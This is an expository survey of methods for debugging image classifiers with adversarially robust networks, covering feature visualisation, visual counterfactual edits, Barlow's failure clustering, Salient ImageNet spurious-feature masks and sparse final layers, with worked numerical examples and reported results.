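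Editing a picture of a monkey that the network had mislabelled "dog" turned the monkey's ear into a dog's eye. In another image mislabelled "dog", a dog's face appeared in empty space. In a picture of fish mislabelled "frog", the heads of two fish became the frog's eyes and a reed became its mouth. Santurkar and colleagues wrote only that such images can suggest why the network went wrong.

Mądry's 2019 talk *Are All Features Created Equal?* showed what appear to be the same three errors. One was an insect classified as a dog, shown next to versions of the image with the top two features amplified. The slide's title called the method a "Useful tool(?)". An earlier slide illustrated why such a tool might be wanted with a skin-cancer model that was more likely to call a tumour malignant if the photograph contained a ruler.

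A calculation with made-up numbers shows how to choose the feature to amplify. Suppose a network has three features and misclassifies an insect as a dog.

| Feature | Activation | Weight for "dog" | Weight for "insect" | Added to dog logit | Added to insect logit | Added to dog's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 0.1 | 3.0 | 0.2 | +2.8 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 1.5 | 0.2 | 1.5 | −1.3 |
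| 3 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.05 | 0.5 | −0.45 |
| Total | | | | 3.25 | 2.2 | +1.05 |

The score for "dog" is 1.05 higher than the score for the other class, which gives "dog" a probability of 74% if these are the only two classes. The first feature adds 2.8 to this difference and the other two reduce it, so the first is the one to amplify.

Santurkar and colleagues ranked features by their contribution to the predicted class's logit alone. That picks the same feature here, but it can also pick one that has no effect on which class wins. For example, a fourth feature, perhaps one that detects legs, might have an activation of 2.5 and a weight of 1.6 for both classes. It would rank first because it adds 4.0 to the dog logit, but it adds the same amount to the insect logit. Ranking features by how much they add to the dog logit's lead over the insect logit avoids this problem.

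Amplifying a feature shows what the feature detects. It is weaker evidence of which part of the original photograph activated the feature, because gradient ascent draws the pattern wherever that raises the activation fastest, which could be an empty patch of background. Covering the suspected part and running the model again can check this. In the example, the label changes to "insect" if the first activation falls below 1.25. Researchers later used the same kind of ascent, called a feature attack, to look for failures that recur across a dataset.

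### Editing towards the wrong class and the right one

One can also skip the individual features and edit the image to raise the probability of a whole class. Augustin, Meinke and Hein (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness on In- and Out-Distribution Improves Explainability*, used robust models in this way to make visual counterfactuals, which are edited versions of an image, close to the original, that the model assigns to another class. For an image *x*, a class *c* and a budget ε, they looked for

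$$x^{(c)} = \arg\max_{\|x'-x\|_2\le\varepsilon} P_c(x')$$

among images with valid pixel values. They applied this to photographs that their models had misclassified, and edited each one both towards its correct class and towards the wrong class that the model had predicted. As a debugging procedure, this works as follows.

1. Check that the image's label is correct, and note the right class and the class the model chose.
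2. Set a budget several times larger than the one used in training, so that the edit will be visible.
3. Run PGD on the image to raise the wrong class's log-probability, scaling the gradient to a fixed length at every step.
4. Return to the original photograph and do the same for the right class, with the same budget.
5. Subtract the original from both edits and compare the differences. The first edit tends to strengthen whatever already counted towards the wrong class, and the second adds what was missing or removes what misled the model.
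6. Turn the suspected cause into a change that one can make to other photographs, such as adding a ruler. Make the change and count how many predictions it alters.

Scaling the gradient matters most for the edit towards the wrong class, which may already have a high predicted probability. Suppose there are two classes and the gradient of the difference between their logits has length 10. The gradient of the wrong class's log-probability then has length 1 when the model is 90% confident in that class, and 0.01 when it is 99.9% confident. Without scaling, the edit would barely change the image. But scaling also magnifies the noise in a confident model's gradient, so it is safer to follow the gradient of the difference between the two logits.

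Augustin and colleagues edited images using CIFAR-10 models, with budgets from 0.5 to 3. The edits added pointed ears for cats, wheels for cars and antlers for deer, often at a budget of only 1.

### Training for low confidence on unrelated images

A counterfactual tells people little if the model becomes confident before anything recognisable has appeared. Augustin and colleagues found that adversarially trained models often do this when the starting image belongs to none of their classes. Their remedy, called RATIO, adds a second term to adversarial training:

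$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_2\le\varepsilon_1} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{u}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_2\le\varepsilon_2} L(\theta, u+\delta, \text{uniform})\right]$$

Here *u* is an unrelated image, and the second loss is lowest when the model gives every class the same probability. The attacker tries to raise the model's confidence on *u*, while training pushes the class probabilities toward being equal. The table shows results on CIFAR-10. Its last column gives the average probability of the top class on datasets of unrelated images.

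| Training (l2 budget) | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under l2 attack, 0.5 | Confidence on unrelated images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 96.2% | 0.0% | 62.0% |
| Adversarial (0.5) | 90.8% | 70.4% | 55.8% |
| Adversarial (0.25) | 94.0% | 65.0% | 55.2% |
| RATIO (0.25) | 93.5% | 70.5% | 33.9% |

Augustin and colleagues judged the edits by eye, but they also printed random selections to avoid showing only the best ones. On CIFAR-10, edits made with RATIO looked about as good as those from the adversarially trained model with a budget of 0.5. RATIO's clearest gain was on SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs. RATIO and adversarial training with a budget of 0.25 had nearly the same accuracy under attack there (64.8% and 63.0%), but the adversarially trained model's edits contained far more artefacts. Accuracy under attack therefore does not fully determine how useful a model is for making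 edits.

The SVHN experiment also revealed errors in the data. Every model misclassified the same 199 test images, often because the label was wrong or referred to a digit at the side instead of the one in the centre. In a random selection of these images, four of the first eight had obviously wrong labels. These errors were visible without editing the images, which is a good reason to check the label first.

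On Restricted ImageNet, Augustin and colleagues edited an unrelated image towards "fish" and a person appeared, because many of the training photographs of fish show an angler holding the catch. They listed this as a failure of image generation, but it is useful for debugging because it suggests that the model uses people as evidence for fish.

Other failures were less informative. Edits between "car" and "truck" could move the model's confidence from 0 to 1 even though a person couldn't see what had changed. On larger photographs, new features often looked like a transparent layer over the original, or several dog heads appeared instead of one. Augustin and colleagues suspected that these problems came from the l2 budget, which favours many small changes over a few large ones.

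### Keeping the edit on the object

Boreiko, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Sparse Visual Counterfactual Explanations in Image Space*, kept the objective, with the log-probability in place of the probability, and changed the norm. The general norm is

$$\|\delta\|_p = \left(\sum_i |\delta_i|^p\right)^{1/p}$$

and they chose *p* = 1.5. Changing one pixel value by 1 and changing 10,000 values by 0.01 each cost the same under the l2 norm, but the spread-out change costs 100 times as much under the l1 norm and about 4.6 times as much under the l1.5 norm. The l1.5 norm therefore discourages edits to the whole background without forcing the edit into a handful of pixels.

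For a linear score, the best l1.5 perturbation changes each pixel value in proportion to the square of its gradient rather than to the gradient itself. A pixel with twice the gradient gets four times the change, unless it reaches black or full brightness first.

PGD needs a quick way to bring an image back within the budget, and no efficient one exists for the l1.5 norm. Boreiko and colleagues therefore adapted the Frank–Wolfe method. At each step it finds the allowed image *s* that would raise the log-probability most if the gradient stayed constant, then moves part of the way towards it:

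$$x^{t+1} = (1-\gamma)\,x^t + \gamma\, s$$

A mixture of two allowed images is also allowed, so the edit never leaves the budget.

They compared the three norms on ImageNet, using an l2-robust ResNet-50 that they had fine-tuned to resist attacks under several norms. Eighteen machine-learning researchers looked at edits of 94 images and marked which ones seemed realistic, which added meaningful features of the target class, and which made subtle but understandable changes. The table also gives the FID and the overlap between the changed pixels and the object.

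| Norm of the edit | FID | Overlap with object | Realistic | Meaningful | Subtle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| l1 | 22.6 | 0.05 | 23.5% | 37.5% | 34.7% |
| l1.5 | 14.8 | 0.38 | 38.2% | 63.1% | 49.1% |
| l2 | 15.5 | 0.35 | 33.8% | 64.0% | 41.5% |

The l1.5 edits did somewhat better than the l2 edits on realism and subtlety, and equally well on meaningful features. But participants called fewer than four in ten of the l1.5 edits realistic. Participants judged only how the edits looked, so the study doesn't show whether the edits help people find errors.

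### A watermark on green apples

The best evidence that such edits can find errors comes from the ImageNet class "Granny Smith", a green apple. Boreiko and colleagues noticed that edits towards this class, such as one to a photograph of a bell pepper, kept adding text-like shapes. Almost none of the Granny Smith training photographs contained ordinary text, so they suspected watermarks. Of the 1,300 training images, 90 had watermarks, 53 of them from the picture agency iStockphoto. No other class seemed to have so many copies of one watermark.

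They then added an imitation of this watermark to the test images. Precision is the share of images the model labels "Granny Smith" that show one, and recall is the share of Granny Smith images that the model labels correctly. Each cell gives the value before and after adding the watermark.

| Model | Overall accuracy | Granny Smith precision | Granny Smith recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust ResNet-50 | 57.5% → 50.4% | 61.1% → 43.8% | 73.3% → 70.0% |
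| Standard ResNet-50 | 76.0% → 62.3% | 90.3% → 53.2% | 93.3% → 83.3% |
| EfficientNet-B7, trained with extra data | 86.6% → 84.1% | 90.3% → 68.3% | 93.3% → 93.3% |

Precision for Granny Smith is a better measure here than overall accuracy, because the watermark contains lines that resemble other classes, such as safety pins and bows, but nothing that looks like an apple. That precision fell in all three models. Boreiko and colleagues had found the problem using a robust model, but two models without adversarial training also had it.

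The watermark's effect is real but small. The percentages are consistent with a test set of about 30,000 images, including 30 Granny Smith photographs. If so, the number of images wrongly labeled Granny Smith rose from 14 to 27 for the robust network and from 3 to 22 for the standard ResNet-50, an increase of less than one per thousand images. The text-like shapes in the edits showed which way the watermark pushes the prediction, but the test on new images was needed to measure how often it changes the label.

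Edits of a coral reef picture led to a second discovery. Editing it towards "tiger shark" produced a shark coming in from the left, but editing it towards "white shark" produced only a grid. Many white shark training photographs include parts of the cage that protects the diver, which would explain the grid. Boreiko and colleagues noticed this without needing a photograph of a white shark, which is an advantage over saliency maps. The evidence is weaker than for the watermark, because it consists of the edits and the training photographs, without a count of how many predictions a cage changes.

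An edit that makes no sense may come from the choice of norm rather than from anything the model has learned, since Boreiko and colleagues' own comparison shows that the same model gives different pictures under different norms. They argue that such an edit means the budget was too small, the model had learned the wrong features, or the edit shows a spurious one, and that none of this is a fault of the method. That explanation overlooks the choice of norm, which is part of the method.

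### Edits of retinal photographs

Explanations are more useful in medicine than in most fields, but the loss of accuracy from adversarial training also matters more. In *Visual explanations for the detection of diabetic retinopathy from retinal fundus images*, Boreiko, Ilanchezian and colleagues (2022) tried to get both useful explanations and high accuracy by averaging the probabilities of a standard and a robust ResNet-50. The networks detect diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina caused by diabetes, in photographs of the back of the eye. The edits again maximise the log-probability of a chosen class, with a limit on their size, and stay inside the outline of the eye.

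Boreiko and colleagues evaluated the result on 41 images. They took the pixels that each edit changed most and measured how much these overlapped with lesions that experts had outlined.

| Model | Accuracy | Accuracy under l2 attack, 0.1 | Overlap with lesions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 89.5% | 15.2% | 0.07 |
| Robust | 78.4% | 66.6% | 0.13 |
| Average of both | 89.7% | 19.4% | 0.13 |

The combined model matched the standard network's accuracy and the robust network's overlap. That overlap, 0.13, is still low, and two established saliency methods did about as well or slightly better, at 0.14 and 0.15. Boreiko and colleagues think the main advantage of the edits is that they show how a picture would have to change, which a saliency map cannot do.

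The edits may mainly explain the robust network, even if the accuracy comes mainly from the standard one. A small perturbation can push the standard network's probability for "healthy" close to 1, after which its gradient almost vanishes. The average of the two networks' probabilities can then exceed 90% only if the robust network gives "healthy" at least 80%, so the robust network determines most of what the edit must change in the image.

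Edits towards "healthy" smoothed out the lesions, which suggests that the model had learned the right signs. They did not change an artefact near the optic nerve that is unrelated to the disease. But they also often covered lesions with newly drawn blood vessels, which raised the model's score for "healthy" even though a doctor would not accept this as healing. Later work, such as *Generating Realistic Counterfactuals for Retinal Fundus and OCT Images using Diffusion Models* (2023), used image generators for more realistic edits.

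### Shortest paths through robust features

*Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues, January 2026) explains a standard classifier and uses a robust network, an adversarially trained ResNet-50, only to measure how different two images are. The edited images come from StyleGAN, a generator that turns a list of numbers *z* into an image *g(z)*, so they all look roughly like photographs.

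The method looks for a geodesic, the shortest path between two points on a curved surface. It represents the path as a series of images and minimises

$$E = \frac{1}{2\,\delta t}\sum_i\sum_k w_k\,\|h_k(g(z_{i+1})) - h_k(g(z_i))\|_2^2$$

where *h_k* gives the activations of the robust network's *k*-th chosen layer, *w_k* corrects for the layer's size, and δ*t* is one divided by the number of steps. Squaring the distances favours even steps. Two steps of lengths 1 and 3 cost 1 + 9 = 10, while two of length 2 cost 8.

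The path first runs from the original photograph to a real image of the target class, such as from a cat to a dog. The optimiser straightens the path while keeping both ends fixed, then releases the far end and adds the classifier's loss for "dog" to the objective. At regular intervals, the method moves the end of the path to the nearest point that the classifier still classifies as a dog, so the final image is a dog that resembles the original cat in pose and background.

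Zaher and colleagues tested this method on animal faces, human faces and plant leaves. On animal faces it changed the classifier's label 95% of the time, compared with 92% to 98% for four earlier methods that also search among a generator's images. The earlier method REVISE changed the label most often, but in the features of a second robust network, its edits were closer to training images of other classes than to those of the target class. The new method therefore mainly exposed errors in other explanation methods, whose edits had changed the label without showing the target class.

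Several of the measures in this comparison used robust networks, which favours a method that optimises robust features, although the method also did best on the ordinary FID and LPIPS. Zaher and colleagues also tested following the plain gradient among the generator's images, without a special measure of distance. Replacing the standard classifier with a robust one lowered the FID from 25.4 to 13.2, compared with 8.5 for the geodesic method. A robust classifier alone therefore provides much of the improvement in realism.

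When used to debug a standard model, the method has the same drawback as other techniques that add a prior. The generator and the robust distance measure tend to keep imperceptible patterns out of the edit, so the visible change may differ from what caused the original mistake. Diffusion-based edits for standard models have the same problem.

### How far to edit

An edit makes no visible change if its budget is too small, and some pairs of classes are too far apart for an edit to turn one into the other. Participants in the study of sparse edits gave their lowest ratings to a paddle edited towards "bearskin", a tall fur hat, because no norm allowed enough change. If the budget is too large, the edit paints a new object over the old one. The result then shows which features the model associates with dogs in general, but much less about why it classified this particular insect as a dog.

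In an example from the retinal study, the combined model gave a diseased eye a 95% probability of disease. As Boreiko and colleagues raised the budget in four equal steps, the probability of "healthy" rose to 74%, 95%, 99% and 100%, and the edit covered larger areas of the lesions. The first step was enough to change the label, but the later steps made the edit easier to see. For sparse edits, they recommend letting the user vary the budget and watch the picture change.

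The training budget also affects the quality of the edits. In tests on CIFAR-10, networks trained with an l2 budget of 0.1 were not robust enough for good edits. Budgets from 0.25 to 0.75 gave similar results, and a budget of 1 produced more artefacts. Robustness alone was again not enough, as a network trained with random noise kept 71.4% accuracy under l2 attack, but its edits barely changed the image and showed little of the target class.

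### Several edits and the stories they suggest

A misclassified image usually has more than one valid counterfactual. In the three-feature example, the label changes from "dog" to "insect" if the first activation falls by more than 0.75, the second rises by more than 0.81, or the third rises by more than 1.17. The first edit would remove something dog-like, and the other two would add something insect-like. The optimiser returns the edit that changes the pixels least under the chosen norm. Showing only one edit makes that edit look like the only reason for the error.

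Repeating the search from different starting points is a partial check. Zaher and colleagues ran their search 15 times per image with different target images. For cats edited into dogs, the average distance between the results was 0.21 times that between two random dog images. This agreement is reassuring, but some of it arises because the method is designed to pull every result back towards the same photograph.

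An edit that turns the monkey's ear into a dog's eye can persuade people that the network mistook the ear for an eye, even if it did not. An edit towards "dog" has to put an eye somewhere, and the ear may just have been the most convenient dark, round shape. One control is to edit the same photograph towards "cat", a class the model did not predict. If the ear becomes an eye again, that change does little to explain why the model chose "dog". Another control is to make the "dog" edit to photographs of monkeys that the model classified correctly.

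There is some evidence that counterfactuals can teach people something true. In *Counterfactual Visual Explanations*, Goyal, Wu and colleagues (2019) made them by replacing a region of one photograph with a region from a photograph of another class, without using gradient edits. People learning to tell bird species apart did better when they saw these explanations along with the training examples. But the correct species were already known. Someone debugging a model does not know why it failed, and has to find out by changing new photographs and counting the errors, as with the watermark.

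## How are recurring failures found across a whole dataset?

Boreiko and colleagues found the watermark because they happened to look at edits towards one class out of a thousand. A systematic search would go through every class, pick out groups of images on which the model fails unusually often, and show someone what the images in each group have in common. Notes on every image, such as "rainy" or "low light", would make this easy, but writing them by hand is expensive, and people may not think of the attributes that affect the model. *Understanding Failures of Deep Networks via Robust Feature Extraction* (Singla, Nushi and colleagues, 2020) uses the representation of a robust network in place of such notes. The method is called Barlow, after the perceptual psychologist Horace Barlow.

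### Barlow step by step

Barlow uses two networks. One is the model being debugged, which may be a standard network. The other, a ResNet-50 adversarially trained on ImageNet with an l2 budget of 3, only provides descriptions of the images.

1. Run every image through the robust network and record the 2,048 entries of its representation. Each entry, or feature, serves as a rough measure of something in the image, such as a buckle or greenery.
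2. Run the model to debug on the same images and record which ones it gets wrong.
3. Choose a group of images. Grouping by label takes all images labelled "purse" and helps explain which purses the model misses. Grouping by prediction takes all images that the model calls "purse" and helps explain what it mistakes for one.
4. Within the group, keep the 20 features that have the most mutual information with failure. Mutual information measures how much the value of a feature reduces uncertainty about whether the model is wrong.
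5. Fit a decision tree that predicts failure from these features. Each level of the tree splits the images by whether one feature is above or below a threshold, and the groups at the end are called leaves. The tree has at most three levels, because people can keep only a few conditions in mind.
6. Keep the leaves that have a high error rate and contain a good share of the errors. Singla and colleagues mostly required an error rate 10 points above the group's average and at least 20% of its errors.
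7. Visualise the features that define these leaves, so that a person can name them.

For the last step, Barlow displays the photographs that activate a feature most, but these can have several things in common. One set all showed sky, water and ground. A heatmap helps narrow these down. It takes the grid of activations that the network averages to get the feature, and stretches it over the image. For this set, the heatmap highlighted the ground.

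Heatmaps can be ambiguous too. For a feature that responded to monkeys, they covered the body in one photograph, the tail in another and the face in a third. A feature attack is direct feature visualisation that starts from a photograph which already activates the feature strongly. In this case, it resolved the ambiguity by adding limbs and tails against a green background.

Singla and colleagues took 500 steps of size 1, with an l2 budget of 500. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, this budget sets no limit, because an all-black and an all-white image of 224 by 224 pixels are only 388 apart in l2 distance. The resulting image therefore exaggerates the feature and shows little about how strongly the original photograph contained it.

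The feature attack is the only step in Barlow that uses an input gradient. The other steps use only activations, so Barlow uses adversarial training mainly to get a representation whose entries people can name.

### Measuring a cluster of errors

Let *S* be the chosen group of images and *C* a cluster within it, such as one leaf of the tree. The error rate is the share of images in the cluster that the model gets wrong, and the error coverage is the share of all the group's errors that fall in the cluster:

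$$ER(C) = \frac{\text{errors in } C}{\text{images in } C}, \qquad EC(C) = \frac{\text{errors in } C}{\text{errors in } S}$$

The base error rate is the error rate of the whole group. To score a tree, Singla and colleagues defined the average leaf error rate, which weights each leaf's error rate by its error coverage:

$$ALER = \sum_{l} ER(C_l)\times EC(C_l)$$

This is the expected error rate of the leaf that contains a randomly chosen model error. The usual measures of a classifier would be misleading here because a decision tree predicts the more likely outcome in each leaf. If the model fails on 45% of images in a leaf, against 20% overall, the tree would still predict success for every image there and miss all the failures, even though the leaf is a useful finding.

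A standard ResNet-50 misclassified 30.85% of the roughly 1,300 ImageNet training images labelled "purse", or about 400 images. The best single split of these images used a feature that the heatmaps and feature attacks linked to buckles. Images with an activation below 0.3641 had an error rate of 41.79% and accounted for 64.09% of the errors.

The low-buckle leaf contains 64.09% of the 401 errors, or 257. Its error rate is 41.79%, so it must contain 257 / 0.4179 = 615 images. The other 685 images account for the remaining 144 errors.

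| Purse images | Images | Errors | Error rate | Share of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buckle feature low | 615 | 257 | 41.8% | 64.1% |
| Buckle feature high | 685 | 144 | 21.0% | 35.9% |
| All | 1,300 | 401 | 30.85% | 100% |

The average leaf error rate is then 0.4179 × 0.6409 + 0.210 × 0.3591 = 0.3433, which matches the reported value and is about 3.5 percentage points above the base error rate.

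The difference between the leaves is about eight standard errors, far too large to be due to chance, even after a search through 2,048 features. But the buckle feature predicts individual failures poorly. The model still correctly classifies 58% of the purses that score low on the feature, and the split removes only about 4% of the uncertainty about which purses it will misclassify. Singla and colleagues intended such rules to guide engineers rather than to make predictions.

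If missing buckles caused the whole difference, a repair that lowered the low-buckle error rate to 21% would prevent about 128 of the 401 errors. However, Singla and colleagues describe their analysis as correlational and leave causal tests to later research. Purses without a visible buckle may also be softer, further away or partly hidden by a person's arm, and any of these could be the real cause.

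### Spurious and overemphasised features

Singla and colleagues call a purse's buckle an overemphasised feature because it is part of the purse but the model depends on it too much. They suggest masking buckles in the training images. For a spurious feature, such as greenery around a monastery, they suggest adding photographs with other backgrounds. Both are among the failures they found in the standard network, again with a single split.

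| Group | Condition | Error rate in group | Error rate in leaf | Share of errors in leaf |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled "hog" | Pinkish animal low | 33.2% | 68.4% | 78.4% |
| Labelled "tiger cat" | Close-up of face low | 49.7% | 87.5% | 44.6% |
| Labelled "monastery" | Greenery low | 38.6% | 63.5% | 35.4% |
| Predicted "Rhodesian ridgeback" | Dog collar low | 20.9% | 31.8% | 45.6% |

In the dog-collar case, the model labeled every image in the group a Rhodesian ridgeback, a breed of dog, so the errors are images of other things. These predictions are wrong 32% of the time when the collar feature is low and 16% of the time when it is high. This difference alone does not show that the model treats a collar as evidence for the breed.

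But a model that ignored collars could produce the same numbers. Out of 1,000 such predictions, the collar feature would be low in 204 of the 791 correct ones and 95 of the 209 wrong ones. This difference could arise if ridgebacks wore collars more often in these photographs than the animals that resemble them. Testing whether the model uses the collar would require adding collars to images of other dogs and counting how many the model then labels as ridgebacks.

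Clusters of this kind are common. With a single split, 59.6% of classes grouped by label and 21.1% of classes grouped by prediction had a leaf that met both thresholds. With three-level trees, these shares rose to 90.0% and 64.9%. But Singla and colleagues fitted and scored each tree on the same images, so some of the improvement from deeper trees may come from fitting chance patterns.

### Can people use the results?

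A rule about feature 1,456 helps only if someone can recognise the feature as a buckle. Singla and colleagues tested how well people recognise features with 312 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. The workers saw 1,200 visualisations and gave 5,971 answers, nearly always five per visualisation. For more than 800 features, their average ratings for ease of description and for confidence were both above 3.

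The workers found heatmaps most useful in 43% of answers, feature attacks in 18%, both in 32%, and neither in 7%. Feature attacks therefore helped in about half of the cases and heatmaps in about three quarters, which suggests that the gradient-based feature attacks are useful but are not the main aid.

People who found a feature easy to describe did not always describe it the same way. For one such feature, in images the model predicted to be scuba divers, the short descriptions included "tube or human", "glowing faces" and "monkey-like". An engineer who chose the wrong description might collect the wrong photographs.

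The study also did not include a standard network for comparison. Singla and colleagues compared robust and standard features by eye for five classes, found the robust ones much easier to interpret, and encouraged others to test this with people.

In a second study, 14 machine-learning practitioners at Microsoft each spent an hour with Barlow, imagining they were about to deploy a robust ResNet-50. Each examined two groups of images, using two-level trees. The first group came from a set whose features crowd workers had found easy to describe, and the second was chosen at random. All 14 could describe the features for at least one group, and ten could for both. The other four had trouble with features that combined two things, such as sky and wires, or could not see how a feature's appearance related to its activation.

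One participant thought that a feature used for "seat belt" was detecting hair, and another suspected that the model recognised water jugs only in professional photographs or against clean backgrounds. When Singla and colleagues asked participants what they would do about the errors, the most common answer was to collect more data.

Most participants thought the method was useful, but none of them repaired a model, and neither study measured whether a model improved. Neither study had a comparison group that tried something simpler, such as scrolling through the misclassified images.

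### Spurious features behind correct answers

Barlow can miss a spurious feature that usually leads to the right answer. A model that recognises ducks by the water around them makes few mistakes if nearly all the ducks in the data are on water, so the water feature has little mutual information with failure. In *Salient ImageNet*, Singla and Feizi (2021) therefore chose features without looking at errors.

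One study looked for spurious features in 232 classes using a robust ResNet-50. For each class, it averaged each feature's activation over the training images that the model assigned to the class, multiplied the average by the feature's weight for that class, and kept the five features with the largest products. This gave 1,160 pairs of class and feature. For each pair, five crowd workers looked at the images that activated the feature most, along with heatmaps and feature attacks, and decided whether the feature showed the main object, a separate object or the background. By majority vote, the feature was spurious in 160 pairs, meaning it showed a separate object or the background. These pairs were spread over 93 classes. All five features were spurious for "space bar", "miniskirt" and "seat belt".

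The robust network has the same role as in Barlow, and its gradients again only help people name the features. In one case, the heatmap covered both a cougar and some wires, and the feature attack showed that the feature responded to the wires.

Singla and Feizi then extended these labels to more images. For each feature, they took the class's 65 training images with the highest activations and used the heatmaps as masks. In a second study, workers compared the five most activating of these images with the five least activating. For 152 of the 160 spurious features, most workers thought the heatmaps marked the same thing. The resulting dataset has 52,521 images with masks for core features, which belong to the object, and for spurious ones.

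To test whether a model relies on a region, they added random noise there:

$$x + \sigma\,(z\odot m)$$

Here *z* is the noise and *m* is the mask, so a pixel with a mask value of 1 gets the full noise level σ and a pixel with 0.1 gets a tenth of it. The clearest example is "drake", a male duck, which a standard ResNet-50 got right 95.4% of the time. Noise on a spurious region such as the water lowered accuracy by at least 41.5 points, while noise on a core region such as the head lowered it by at most 4.6 points. In 34 of the 93 classes, noise on some spurious feature lowered accuracy by at least 20 points more than noise on some core feature.

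Across all classes, however, four standard networks lost about as much accuracy from noise on core regions as from noise on spurious ones. Noise also adds its own texture as it removes the water, so a drop in accuracy could have more than one cause. Singla and Feizi did not confirm any of the failures on new photographs or test a repair. They also warn that the method may miss features that have no specific location in the image, such as a person's gender.

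Singla, Moayeri and Feizi (2022), in *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet*, extended the labels to all 1,000 classes and found 630 spurious features in 357 of them. They also tried to repair models by adding noise outside the core regions during training and penalising the input gradient there. Accuracy rose by 12 points on images with noise outside the core regions and slightly on clean images. But the training and the test used the same kind of noise, so the model may have learned to tolerate noise more than to ignore backgrounds. In their tests, adversarial training made ResNets more sensitive to spurious features.

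### Sorting photographs instead of adding noise

One can also use the same labels to compare photographs that already differ in how much of a spurious feature they contain. In *Spuriosity Rankings*, Moayeri, Wang and colleagues (2022) put the spurious features of each class on a common scale, then ranked the class's images by the average activation of those features. The otter ranking runs from otters in rippling water to otters on land. They explicitly credit perceptually aligned gradients with making the heatmaps and feature attacks informative enough to label the features.

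The spurious gap is the difference in accuracy between the ten highest-ranked and ten lowest-ranked validation images of each class. All 89 models tested were 10 to 30 points less accurate when the spurious features were missing. This is better evidence than the noise test because the photographs are unaltered, although they still come from ImageNet.

Moayeri and colleagues then tried to repair five models by retraining only the final layer on the 100 lowest-ranked training images from each of the 357 classes, stopping once the gap was below 5 points. This cut the gap by 10 to 20 points and lowered overall accuracy by 1 to 3 points. Retraining on random images from the same classes did not close the gap. Because they used the same robust features to choose the training images and to define the gap, the repaired models could still rely on a spurious feature that nobody had labelled.

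For 15.7% of the classes, the gap was negative, meaning that the models did worse when the spurious feature was present. Accuracy on photographs of car wheels was 54.2 points lower when much of the car was visible than when little of it was, but predicting the type of car for such a picture is hardly an error. For the five classes with the most negative gaps, 80% of the highest-ranked images contained objects from several classes, compared with 8% of the lowest-ranked, so the labels need correcting in these cases.

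Adversarial training needs a lot of data, so Moayeri and colleagues also kept the robust ImageNet features fixed and fitted only a new final layer for each task. On Celeb-A, a collection of celebrity portraits, they found a feature that linked brown skin to the class "brown hair". A model that relied on it would probably fail on people with brown skin and blond hair.

### Making decisions depend on fewer features

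Five features per class are a small sample of the 2,048 that a ResNet-50 combines, and the rest can matter a great deal. In *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021) limited a standard ImageNet network to the ten features with the largest weights for each class, and its accuracy fell from 74.0% to 58.5%. With only the other features, it still reached 55.2%.

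Their solution was to change the network so that a short list is enough. They kept the representation fixed and trained a new final layer with an elastic-net penalty on its weights β:

$$\lambda\left[\frac{1-\alpha}{2}\|\beta\|_2^2 + \alpha\|\beta\|_1\right]$$

The l1 term sets most weights to exactly zero, leaving about 20 to 30 features per class. The table gives the resulting accuracy on ImageNet.

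| Network | Final layer | All features | Ten largest weights | Other features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Ordinary | 74.0% | 58.5% | 55.2% |
| Standard | Sparse | 72.2% | 69.8% | 10.8% |
| Robust | Ordinary | 61.2% | 29.0% | 34.7% |
| Robust | Sparse | 60.0% | 45.8% | 19.8% |

Ten features per class account for nearly all of the accuracy in the standard network but less of it in the robust network, even though the robust network's features are easier to read. Wong and colleagues mainly illustrate their paper with features from robust networks, whose gradients produce readable pictures. The sparse layer makes the list of features short enough to inspect.

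To check whether this helps people, Wong and colleagues showed crowd workers five features that a model used for a class, with their weights but without the class name. The workers then picked which of three photographs they thought the model would score highest for that class. They were right 63.0% of the time for the sparse layer and 35.6% for the ordinary one, where guessing would give 33.3%. Predicting the model's behavior is a more demanding test than judging whether a picture seems clear.

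To debug the model, Wong and colleagues then showed workers photographs from two classes that strongly activated the same feature in the sparse layer. The workers described what the photographs shared and judged whether it was part of each object. Two of the patterns they called spurious were chain-link fences for "ballplayer" and water for "snorkel". When Wong and colleagues edited fences or water into other photographs by hand, the model changed its answer to "ballplayer" or "snorkel". This test confirms the failure directly, but the evidence is a few edited photographs rather than a count of failures.

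Wong and colleagues also found that setting a single feature to zero would correct more than 30% of the sparse model's errors. This alone does not identify the cause, since removing any one of several features might reverse a narrow error. Workers therefore looked at the misclassified images without knowing the true or predicted class. They recognised the predicted class's top feature in 70.7% of the images, but a random feature in only 16.6%, which suggests that the model had often responded to something people could also see. Wong and colleagues suggest adding training images that lack the misleading pattern, such as maracas without red tips, but they did not test whether this works.

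### Growing a feature from a grey image

A model can learn a spurious feature without it causing errors, and people use context too. *Spurious Features Everywhere* (Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues, 2022) therefore looks for harmful spurious features, which are enough to make the model predict a class even when the object is absent. A bird feeder is a harmful feature if the model labels an image of an empty feeder "hummingbird".

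They used the robust ResNet-50 that Boreiko and colleagues had fine-tuned for sparse edits. For an image *x* and a class *k*, let ψ(*x*) list what each entry of the representation contributes to the logit (activation times weight). Hummingbirds at feeders change many of these contributions together, so Neuhaus and colleagues ran a principal component analysis on the training images of each class. This finds directions *v_l*, at right angles to one another, along which the contributions vary most. The part of the logit that belongs to direction *l* is

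$$\alpha_l(x) = \Big(\sum_j v_{l,j}\Big)\,\big\langle v_l,\; \psi(x)-\bar\psi\big\rangle$$

where ψ̄ is the average over the class. Suppose there are only two contributions, and an image exceeds the average by 1 in one and by 2 in the other, so its logit is 3 above average. If the directions are (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6), their shares are 1.4 × 2.2 = 3.08 and 0.2 × (−0.4) = −0.08, which add up to 3. Almost all of this image's advantage comes from the direction (0.6, 0.8).

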